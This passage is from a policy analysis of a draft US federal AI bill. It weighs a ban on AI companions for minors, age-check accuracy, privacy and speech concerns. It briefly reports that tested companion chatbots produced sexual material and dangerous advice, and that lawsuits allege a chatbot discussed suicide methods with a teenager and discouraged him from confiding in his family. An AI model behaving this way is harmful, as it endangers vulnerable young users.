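The mention of a military spending bill in the question on state laws may have led some people to object to the procedure, regardless of their view of the policy. But opposition to blocking state laws does not depend on that wording. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported in May 2025 that 73% of 1,022 voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

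People also seem more certain that social media harms children than that stronger oversight is the remedy. DZRH's *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* reports that in an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 85% thought social media could be addictive for children, but about 60% wanted stronger oversight of the companies.

### Critics who want narrower rules

ITIF thinks much of KOSA is worth passing and says the bill's parental controls and transparency rules would meaningfully protect children. But it argues that KOSA is an online safety bill that does not belong in an AI law, and that packaging it with unrelated proposals prevents proper debate. Omaar (2026) is harsher in *Blackburn’s Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, and calls the draft a "mood board" of old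 grievances against Big Tech.

Frost would reject the distinction between AI and social media. He considers the feeds that profile children and choose what to show them to be some of the world's most advanced AI systems. Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who advises on children's privacy, told Duball that the safety concerns about children using AI are "no less great" than those about the platforms Blackburn first wrote KOSA for.

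Frost is right about the technology, but KOSA would not cover most standalone chatbots, so putting it in an AI bill does little for a child who is attached to one. ITIF's practical point has some support even on Blackburn's own side. *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Daniel Cochrane of IFS, who calls the draft "a great start", said KOSA and the GUARD Act might have the votes to pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest of the draft.

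Child safety is combined with a federal AI law mainly for political reasons. Lennett explains that including it helps win over members of Congress who refuse to limit state laws without child safety provisions. Blackburn was one of those members in 2025. A package can help a provision with little support pass along with a popular one, but it also gives each member more reasons to vote no.

#### Age checks for every chatbot

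ITIF objects that the draft would require intrusive age checks for all chatbots even though its ban covers only companion chatbots. People might stop using a helpful tool if they fear the company will link their private conversations to their real names. They might worry even more if the tool has ties to a foreign government.

The Foundation for American Innovation agrees that age checks serve "an important goal" but wants a design that doesn't require Americans to upload identity documents to private companies. The draft allows other reliable methods, but identity documents are the only method it names.

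IFS calls the GUARD Act's protections "essential" without discussing how much privacy adults would lose to the checks. Senator Hawley, the bill's sponsor, and the Judiciary Committee have since accepted much of the privacy objection by limiting compulsory checks to AI companions. Blackburn's draft therefore has a broader rule than Hawley now proposes. She could adopt the committee's version without giving up the ban.

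#### Companies and their trade groups

No large AI company appears to have taken a public position on the draft. Brian McMillan, vice president of federal affairs at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told Duball that youth safety was an important shared goal but warned against "unworkable provisions" that hinder innovation or raise constitutional questions. He didn't say which provisions he meant or whether the group opposed the bill.

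Companies have little reason to attack child safety rules publicly while trade groups and think tanks raise the objections for them. The companies may also have expected the draft to change, since Blackburn told a Senate committee it was "just a guideline" for starting the discussion, according to Roll Call.

### Free speech objections

The most detailed libertarian criticism, Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad* (2025), appeared in the magazine Reason before the bill text was released and responded to the December summary. Brown argued that lawyers could blame almost anything online for a young client's mental health problems. In her view, the largest companies could afford to fight such claims, but smaller ones would ban a good deal of lawful speech to avoid them. She also quoted Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, who called the duty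 of care for AI developers an invitation to "sue everyone" that would leave only a few giant companies in business.

The March text addresses some of these criticisms. Only governments could enforce either duty of care, so private lawyers could not sue under them. Masnick's concern about costs is more persuasive against Title VII, which lets families sue. Blackburn has also dropped the December ban on sexual material harmful to minors on the largest platforms, which Brown feared would extend to stories with gay and transgender characters.

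On Section 230, however, the March text is worse from Brown's point of view. The December summary would have denied immunity to platforms that purposefully facilitate or solicit content that breaks federal criminal law. Masnick thought even this exception would defeat Section 230's main purpose, because platforms would have to fight long court cases over what "facilitating" meant. The full repeal in the March text would remove, for every kind of case, the early dismissals he wanted to protect.

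ITIF objects to the March text itself on speech grounds. It expects online services to overcorrect by making helpful material on suicide, addiction, eating disorders or sexuality harder for minors, and perhaps everyone, to find. KOSA protects a minor's own searches, but that would not help a recovered patient whose video reaches most of its viewers through recommendations. The draft would not penalize a company for being too cautious, so the company could stop recommending all videos about eating disorders, including that one.

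Blackburn told Mitchell that a law can protect children without restricting anyone's speech, and that the recent verdicts against addictive design supported her. Her argument works well for autoplay or endless scrolling but poorly for recommendations, which a company can hardly make safer without judging lawful videos.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has long opposed the standalone KOSA on similar grounds. It also warned about the scope of Hawley's original GUARD Act. Neither criticism was about Blackburn's draft, but the GUARD Act warning applies equally to Title V.

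### Critics who think it does too little

Calli Schroder, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made the opposite criticism of the draft to ITIF's. She told Duball that it tries to please both the president and people worried about AI's harms. She said it covers so much at once that it fails to deal with AI's problems and "instead enshrines industry interests".

Schroder's published comments do not name the provisions she had in mind. The charge is hard to accept as a judgment on all the children's provisions, since few companies would ask for a ban on a product, criminal fines and a new right for families to sue them. But the draft leaves out some things a privacy group would want. It has no specific rule against selling children's chat histories and no longer requires risk assessments of AI platforms. Its age checks would also add to the sensitive data that chatbot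 companies hold.

Some of the best-known child safety groups do not appear to have taken a position on the draft, though their comments on other proposals suggest what they would look for. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), chief executive James Steyer accepted a federal minimum standard but opposed barring states from passing their own AI safety laws. Fairplay's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Falls Short* (2026) criticized a different AI draft for ignoring several harms that chatbots have already caused children. Blackburn's draft does more about chatbots than that one, so the same criticism would not fully apply to it.

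Blackburn's draft includes proposals from Democratic Senators Durbin, Coons, Welch and Cantwell, but none of them seems to have endorsed it. Duball expected KOSA's inclusion to put Blumenthal in particular in a difficult position, because voting against the draft would also mean voting against his own bill. Blumenthal has not faced that choice because Blackburn never introduced the draft.

Blumenthal and Cantwell set out their conditions in June, when they objected that the House's version of KOSA had no duty of care, covered fewer platforms and overrode state laws, according to *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026). Title IV includes a duty of care, as they wanted. But their condition on state laws had become harder to meet by June, because Blackburn was leading work on a package that would pair KOSA with a three-year block on state AI regulation,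 according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026).

### Three questions that divide them

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that some children have come to harm online. The supporters and critics disagree about three other questions:

1. Do AI companions harm minors enough to justify banning them for everyone under 18, including teenagers who benefit from them?
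2. Would age checks and duties of care cost users too much privacy and lawful speech for the protection they give?
3. Should states stay free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones?

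## Do AI companions harm minors, and would a ban protect them?

Section 504 of Blackburn's draft would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. The case for this ban combines three claims: that chatbots give minors harmful replies, that the replies cause serious harm, and that such harm is common. A tester can prove the first claim in an afternoon. The second is much harder to prove because it requires showing that a child would have been better off without the chatbot. The third requires counting the children harmed. Even if all three are true, the ban would do little good if minors moved to something equally dangerous.

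### How many minors use companions

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, and 72% said they had used an AI companion (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025). This is the most widely quoted figure on teen use. About half used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

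These figures depend on a broad definition. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) says this included tools like ChatGPT, while Futurism says it did not. The survey's wording helps explain the disagreement. According to a presentation by Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey report, the survey told teenagers that it was not about homework helpers, but it gave chatting about your day as an example of companion use. A girl who tells ChatGPT about her day could reasonably have said she used a companion, although ChatGPT may not be one under Title V.

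Narrower questions produce much lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers from autumn 2025. In it, 64% said they used chatbots, mostly to look things up (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%). Only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, avoided the problem of definitions by recording what children did. They used data from an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices, covering 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. A quarter had used ChatGPT, while 2.7% had used the companion app PolyBuzz and 2.0% had used Character.AI. Seven companion apps had at least ten users each. Together, these seven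 reached at most 6.5% of the sample, and less if some children used more than one.

That figure is probably too low for American teenagers. Almost half the children were under 13, and parents who install monitoring software may be stricter than most. For every app except ChatGPT, the researchers detected use from typing inside the app, so they would probably have missed teenagers who used a companion's website or talked to the companion aloud.

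Two later surveys asked about companionship directly. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, some of them adults.

| Source | Who, and when | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
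| Common Sense Media | Ages 13–17, US, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17, US, autumn 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Maheux and colleagues | Ages 4–17, US, September 2024 to April 2025 | Recorded use of the seven companion apps | 6.5% at most |
| The Jed Foundation | Students at 21 US schools and districts, October 2025 to April 2026 | Talk to AI for companionship | More than 10% |
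| Gault, on Gallup | Ages 15–22, 16 countries, published November 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The share of American teenagers who use a product built to be a companion is probably much closer to one in ten than to three in four, though that is still many children. Most minors who confide in a chatbot seem to use a general-purpose assistant, which Title V might not ban.

### Whether chatbots give minors harmful replies

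AI companions do harm minors. Common Sense Media (2025) tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and Futurism reports that Stanford's Brainstorm lab worked on the assessment. All three companions easily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, and one gave a tester a recipe for napalm. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use companions. Internal Meta documents treated "sensual" chats with minors as acceptable, which suggests that some replies of this kind were not accidents.

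Tests like these show what a chatbot can be made to say. Testers deliberately look for failures, so their results don't measure how often an ordinary 14-year-old encounters one. The results also go out of date as companies change their models.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who had used a chatbot, 17% (about 11% of all children in this age group) said it had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult.

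The children decided for themselves what counted as a bad reply, so the 17% could include anything from a crude joke to instructions for self-harm. It could also exclude some of the worst replies, because a girl with an eating disorder may welcome a chatbot's praise for skipping lunch and not report it. The survey's examples of chatbots were general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. If most of the bad replies came from these, a ban on companions would not prevent most of them.

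### Whether the replies cause serious harm

In the Jed Foundation survey, students who used AI for companionship or emotional support were lonelier and had poorer mental health than those who didn't, and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behavior. Nearly all of the students would have been minors, so this is the most relevant study of the group the ban would cover. But the schools were all enrolled in the charity's own programs, so they may not be typical.

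The survey can't show whether the suicidal thoughts or the chatbot use came first. Students reported past suicidal thoughts, and some must have had them before they ever used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, says in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that students already in distress may be more likely to turn to AI. According to Gault, Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a companion and was just as cautious about the cause.

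Common Sense Media's March survey found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower than children who never used AI, averaging 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5. But these comparisons cover every kind of AI, including the summaries at the top of search results, so they are limited evidence about companions.

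The findings on dependence have the same weakness. One in five AI users, and 42% of daily users, said it would be hard to go a month without AI, but teenagers who rely on ChatGPT to write essays would give the same answer as those in love with a fictional character. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on another Common Sense Media survey, found that only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". Most teenagers are evidently not infatuated with their chatbots, though a small group may be. Maheux and colleagues found such a group in their device records. Half of all AI users spent less than about 11 seconds a day typing to AI, but the heaviest user spent nearly three hours.

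The best hint of a causal effect is preliminary. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who led the device study, told OPB that early data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. If studies that follow the same children over time confirm this, the case for restricting companions will be much stronger.

#### The families' lawsuits

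A lawsuit can examine one child's death far more closely than a survey can, because lawyers can obtain the chat logs, medical records and company emails. None of the families' suits has yet done this in public. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026.

Megan Garcia brought the leading case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that extensive and deeply intimate conversations with Character Technologies' chatbots led to his death (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

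In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims would succeed if the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbots caused his death. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it. Title VII of Blackburn's draft would write much the same view into federal law. Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

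The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and Garcia formally dropped the case on 15 October. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York ended their suits against the company the same month. The Colorado case concerned a 13-year-old. All four dismissals were "with prejudice", so the families can't bring the same claims again. According to Moen, the New York filing describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", so the deal probably covers more families than the four known cases.

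A settlement is weak evidence either way, because companies settle weak cases to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial and strong ones to avoid losing. Because of the settlements, no jury will hear experts argue over what the chat logs show, which would have been the most direct test yet of whether an AI companion can cause a suicide.

The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that she blames the chatbot's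 design.

If the Raines' allegations are true, one of the worst known cases involved ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, the ban in Title V might still let a 16-year-old use it. The draft's criminal offense on chatbots that encourage suicide and the duty of care in Title I could apply to it, but section 504 probably would not.

Chatbots have plausibly contributed to some minors' deaths. It doesn't take a large study to see that a chatbot that encourages a suicidal child is dangerous. But the evidence doesn't yet show that AI companions in general make minors' mental health worse.

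### How common serious harm is

Nobody knows whether AI companions harm minors or whether a ban would protect them. News reports are a poor guide. ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* describes an analysis of media coverage of 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. The analysis found that the coverage concentrates on suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations and may overstate the risk.

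Surveys of a thousand or so children can't measure rare events. If AI companions seriously harmed one in 10,000 of the minors who used them, a survey of 1,200 users would most likely find no cases. But Character.AI had 2.1 million accounts registered to minors when it went bankrupt. If each belonged to a different child, that rate would mean 210 seriously harmed children. Supporters of the ban can fairly call that too many, though critics can fairly object that the other 9,999 in every 10,000 would lose a product that had not seriously harmed them.

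AI companion companies are in the best position to count cases of harm to minors because they hold the conversations, but Blackburn's draft no longer requires them to assess these risks.

### Benefits for young users

The best-documented benefit is help with schoolwork. About half of all teenagers in the survey by McClain and colleagues said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for it, and only 3% said they had been of little or no help. *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, reports on a late 2025 survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in those countries. Most said that chatbots helped them understand material more deeply, but many, especially in the United States, felt less creative when they used AI (Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry*). Title V would leave nearly all of this use unaffected,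 because a homework assistant is not a companion.

Emotional support is harder to judge. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* describes a RAND survey of 1,058 people, which found that more than one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked AI for mental health advice. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health asked similar questions of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports that 12% had used AI for their mental health, and 65% said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Many felt better in the short term, but the foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that the relief did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one of several sources of support.

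Companions may be most useful for practicing conversation. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 40% of young AI users had practiced conversations or social skills with AI, including 47% of those who found it hard to make friends. That fits ITIF's argument that a shy teenager can benefit, but the survey didn't measure whether the practice worked. In the 2025 survey, 31% of teenagers found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as talking to real friends (Futurism). That finding could support either ITIF's argument or Hawley's case for the ban.

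The evidence of benefits, like the evidence of harm, relies on what users report and has no comparison group. A boy who felt calmer after talking to a chatbot might have felt just as calm after a walk. Most of the young people who used AI for their mental health (69%) chose tools not designed for that purpose, so these results are mainly about general assistants.

If the ban applied only to AI companions, minors would lose less than ITIF suggests, because few of the known benefits depend on companions. They would lose much more if courts applied the definition to general assistants, or if companies barred minors from general assistants as a precaution.

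### What happened after Character.AI restricted minors

Character.AI has already tried something close to the ban. It ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides, according to Robb. The change should have been a valuable experiment, because a very large number of minors lost the same product at about the same time. Researchers could have compared Character.AI's heaviest young users with similar teenagers on other apps and checked whether those who lost access slept better, felt less lonely or switched to other products.

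There appears to be no published study of this kind, and no count of how many minors moved to general chatbots or to companion apps with fewer safeguards. Indirect evidence suggests that many could have moved easily. The device records from Maheux and colleagues end seven months before the change, and they show that PolyBuzz already had more young users than Character.AI and that at least five other companion apps were in use. ChatGPT had more than nine times as many users as either PolyBuzz or Character.AI.

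Children were still confiding in AI four months after the restriction, when Common Sense Media found that 37% of young AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. This suggests that closing one large companion service left plenty of alternatives, but we can't tell whether anyone switched without a comparable figure from before November 2025.

The draft's ban would be harder to avoid than one company's policy, because it would cover every companion offered in the United States and require evidence of age. Age limits that rely on a child's word don't work. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. But a law can't do much about websites run by people whom American courts can't reach, and those sites are likely to have the fewest safeguards. Children who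 moved to them from Character.AI could be worse off than before.

The company filed for bankruptcy eleven months later. In its court filing, it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Losing young users may have contributed, but the lawsuits that led the company to exclude them may have too, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that excluding minors is ruinous.

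### Rival designs in Congress

Two other Senate bills would regulate chatbots for children without banning companions. One is the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), which Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) says it would require companies to assess risks before children can use a chatbot and to pay for an independent child safety audit every year. Chatbots could not mimic human emotions to isolate children or foster unhealthy emotional dependence. If a child were at risk of imminent harm, the company would have to offer outside crisis help and promptly notify the parents. The bill would also ban advertising to children and, unless a parent consents, the sale of their data. Blackburn's draft has no such ban on selling chat histories.

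The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz introduced in April, relies on parents, who could use a family account to set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. The Commerce Committee's August package also includes family accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the CHATBOT Act and objects to a single federal mandate for how teenagers get access to AI in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

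ITIF, which opposes the ban, published its own plan in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). A parent could mark a phone or computer as a child's, and its operating system would signal to apps that the user is underage. Apps with age-restricted content would have to block that user. ITIF also wants better parental controls, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and safeguards for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. It rejects age checks for all users and time limits set by law. Ambrose calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents.

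| Design | How it would protect minors | What finding would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion ban (Title V and the GUARD Act) | Keeps everyone under 18 off companions | Minors who lose access do better than similar minors who keep it, and few move to riskier services |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Makes companies find and remove dangerous features, and respond to crises | Specific features or replies cause most of the harm, and companies can remove them without excluding minors |
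| CHATBOT Act | Lets parents limit use | Children come to less harm when parents use the controls, and parents of the children most at risk do use them |
| ITIF's plan | Lets parents flag a child's device, and adds safeguards for crises | Serious harm is rare outside crises, and most parents would set the flag |

One problem with the designs that depend on parents is that the children most likely to confide in a chatbot often have the least help at home. In the survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation, young people were two to three times as likely to use AI for their mental health if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know that professional help was possible. Many parents also don't know what their children use. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots, while only about half of parents thought their teenager did.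 Family accounts would probably work well for families that already talk about these things, and less well for others.

The crisis rules in the SAFE KIDS Act and ITIF's plan have clearer support. According to Common Sense Media, only 39% of children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI said a chatbot had ever told them where to get mental health support. Among those who often or sometimes felt lonely, the figure was 48%. Companies could do more, though not every complaint about a bad day calls for a hotline number. Notifying parents could save a child's life, but it is riskier than offering a number. A teenager who expects a chatbot to report her may not tell it that she is suicidal, and some parents are a danger to their children.

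The SAFE KIDS Act also removes the need to decide which products are companions. It would cover a homework assistant that a 16-year-old tells about her breakup, whatever its maker designed it to do. But someone would have to decide when a sympathetic reply becomes an attempt to foster "unhealthy" dependence, and companies and regulators would surely disagree.

The best-established fact is that chatbots sometimes give minors harmful replies, so the evidence now favors rules aimed at those replies, whatever kind of chatbot gives them. A ban is still defensible as a precaution, because companions offer minors few proven benefits and waiting for proof of harm could mean more deaths. Congress could also do both, banning companions for minors and applying the SAFE KIDS Act's audits and crisis rules to the general assistants they could still use. The audits would at least start to produce the figures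 that both sides lack.

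## Age checks, privacy and free speech

To keep minors off AI companions, Title V would require everyone who uses any chatbot to prove their age. An adult looking for a recipe would go through the same check as a teenager looking for an AI companion.

### How companies can check an age

Users can prove their age by photographing a driver's license or passport. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, and a selfie usually confirms that it belongs to the user. A genuine document gives an exact date of birth, so this method can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. It fails when a teenager borrows an older brother's license and the selfie check is poor, and it shuts out adults who have no document. It also gives the company much more information than it needs, such as the user's name and often an address.

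Face-based age estimation uses only a photograph. Developers train a model on pictures of people whose ages they know, and the model then estimates the age of someone in a new photo. The company doesn't need to identify the person and can delete the photo immediately, but it gets only an approximate age.

The Australian Government distinguishes both of these from age inference, which uses information a company already has. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a form of age inference for ChatGPT that predicts from an account's behavior whether the user is under 18. Adults wrongly classified as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie or a document.

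With a device-level signal, someone sets an age once, on the phone, and the operating system shares with each app only whether the user is old enough. The child flag that Ambrose proposes for ITIF works this way. Its main attraction is that chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal information. But it would not satisfy Title V, because parents would choose whether to set the flag, and a phone without one could belong to an adult or to a child whose parents never set it. A signal based on a typed birth date would probably fail too, because the draft does not accept that as proof of age.

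### Error rates near 18

The best public figures on estimating age from faces come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested developers' algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. They have since updated the results several times.

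In the August 2025 update, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos. With an error that large, a cutoff of 18 can't reliably catch 17-year-olds. Companies therefore often use a rule called Challenge-25, which passes anyone who looks 25 or older and requires everyone else to prove their age in another way. How well the rule works depends on how many minors the software estimates to be 25 or older.

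One of the best algorithms, from the French company Idemia, had an error rate of 0.1% for 14-year-olds and 1.9% for 17-year-olds. The worst had rates of 25% and 52%. The draft requires a method that works "reliably and accurately" but doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the Attorney General or a court would have to decide which of these products are good enough.

Error rates also varied by sex and region of birth. Most algorithms passed more underage girls than boys. One from the company Regula passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. A ban that relied on that algorithm would protect some children less than others.

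Newer algorithms are more accurate. In NIST's results of 15 May 2026, the lowest rate of minors wrongly passing a Challenge-25 check was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Vendors tend to quote more favorable numbers. Biometric Update reported that the chief executive of Yoti, a British age-checking company, cited an average error of 1.71 years, but that figure was for white men aged 18 to 30 in good photographs.

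The algorithms are likely to be less reliable in real use than in NIST's tests, which did not include disguises, makeup or attempts to fool the camera. Their estimates are also unstable, so a teenager could benefit from retrying the scan. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute video of a colleague, his estimated age varied considerably, even while he sat still. If each attempt had an independent 1.9% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 17% of the time. Repeated scans of the same face are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a company that allowed unlimited attempts would still have a weaker check than its error rate suggests.

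Australia tested age checks more broadly before it introduced a minimum age for social media. Its trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, and the government announced that age checks were effective, "practical and achievable". But the trial's report describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where the checks are less reliable. Biometric Update concluded that a service that wants to be sure its users are 18 or older should probably set the limit at 21. At a limit of 13, the systems wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, said the results showed "significant gaps and margins of error".

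Face estimation is good at telling a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old but bad at telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so these findings don't really conflict. Under a ban that ends at 18, the oldest minors are therefore the most likely to get past the check, and young adults bear most of the inconvenience.

### A million users

Suppose a company offers both a general assistant and a companion, and has a million users: 900,000 adults aged 18 to 71, spread evenly by age, and 100,000 minors, with equal numbers aged 14, 15, 16 and 17. It checks them all with a face scan. At the error rates NIST measured on the immigration office photos, this would happen:

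| Algorithm and rule | Minors who pass as adults | Adults the scan does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia, must look 25 | 825 | 126,000 |
| Idemia, must look 28 | 300 | 174,600 |
| Yoti, must look 25 | 3,325 | 82,800 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (weakest in the test), must look 25 | 38,700 | 43,200 |

The 825 minors in the first row are 100,000 multiplied by 0.825%, the average of Idemia's error rates for the four ages. The 126,000 adults are 14% of 900,000. Raising the age to 28 would keep out another 525 minors and turn away another 48,600 adults, or about 93 adults for each additional minor.

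The adults could still use the assistant, and would lose access only to the companion until they proved their age another way. If a tenth of them had no document or refused to show one, 12,600 adults would remain unable to use the companion. Anyone who refused every kind of age check would lose access to the assistant as well.

Most of the 126,000 would be in their late teens and early twenties, because an accurate scan should estimate their age as below 25. A chatbot with a younger audience would turn away a larger share of its adult users.

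This arrangement depends on a second check for people the scan doesn't accept. The Australian Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* examined such multi-step systems as a way to reduce errors. But Title V says every user must go through every method. Read literally, that rule would force the company either to ask all million users for documents, which would make the scan pointless, or to rely on the scan alone, which would leave 126,000 adults with no way to correct the mistake. The Judiciary Committee's version avoids this problem.

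### Where age checks are already in force

#### Britain

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The largest pornography sites complied. In December 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined one company £1 million for running adult sites without adequate checks.

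Many people also avoided the checks. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and Ofcom reported that daily use of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 people before the rules to more than 1.4 million in August. By November it had fallen to around 900,000. The figures don't show how many of these people were children, and adults who disliked handing over a document also had a reason to use a VPN. Some users of the chat service Discord fooled its face scan by showing it a video game character, and NIST did not test this sort of trick.

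#### Australia

Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since 10 December 2025. About a month later, the government said platforms had removed or restricted around 4.7 million accounts. This figure measures compliance by companies, not how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

The Australian law requires platforms to offer a reasonable alternative to government identity documents for proving age, whereas Title V would let a company accept only those documents. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have also required age checks for AI companions that can produce sexual or self-harm material. Title V would exclude minors from all AI companions, regardless of what they can produce.

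#### American states

About half the states require age checks on pornography sites. Louisiana's law came first, in January 2023. Pornhub has since blocked visitors from most states with such laws.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and colleagues, used Google data to measure how searches changed after age-verification laws took effect. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The searches came from both adults and minors, so the study can't show how many children the laws protected. It does show that many users will move to a service that ignores the law if one is easy to find. Companion app users who did the same would move from an app with some safeguards to one with none.

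VPNs might undermine Title V less than they have undermined state laws, because users couldn't avoid a national rule by appearing to be in another state. But a VPN can just as easily make an American teenager appear to be in Canada, and the draft doesn't mention VPNs. A company would have to check the ages of its users worldwide or accept that some Americans would avoid the checks by appearing to be abroad.

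### What happens to the data

In October 2025, Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Users had submitted the photographs to appeal decisions about their age, and an outside customer service company held them. A year earlier, the news site 404 Media had reported that AU10TIX, a firm that checks documents for large platforms, had left administrator login details exposed online for more than a year.

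The Discord case is especially relevant to the draft because it links the accuracy of age checks to their security. A face scan may store no data, but each adult it mistakes for a minor has to prove their age another way, usually with a document. In the example above, face scans would lead to up to 126,000 requests for this more intrusive proof.

Title V's limits on age data would help with some of these problems. If courts read it strictly, the ban on sharing would have kept Discord's photographs away from an outside contractor. In a bankruptcy like Character.AI's, the company also could not transfer age data to "any other entity", which appears to include a buyer, so the buyer might have to check everyone's age again.

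The limits are weaker on data that the company keeps. The draft requires encryption when a company transmits age data but only "reasonable" security when it stores them, and both of these leaks involved stored material or access to it. The draft also doesn't expressly stop a company from using the data for other purposes. A company that learned a user's exact age from her passport could arguably use that age to choose which advertisements to show her. People whose documents leaked could not sue under Title V.

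#### The FTC's policy statement

Federal privacy law is an obstacle to age checks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires many online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. A service that photographs a user's face to check her age may therefore break the law if she is under 13 and her parent hasn't consented.

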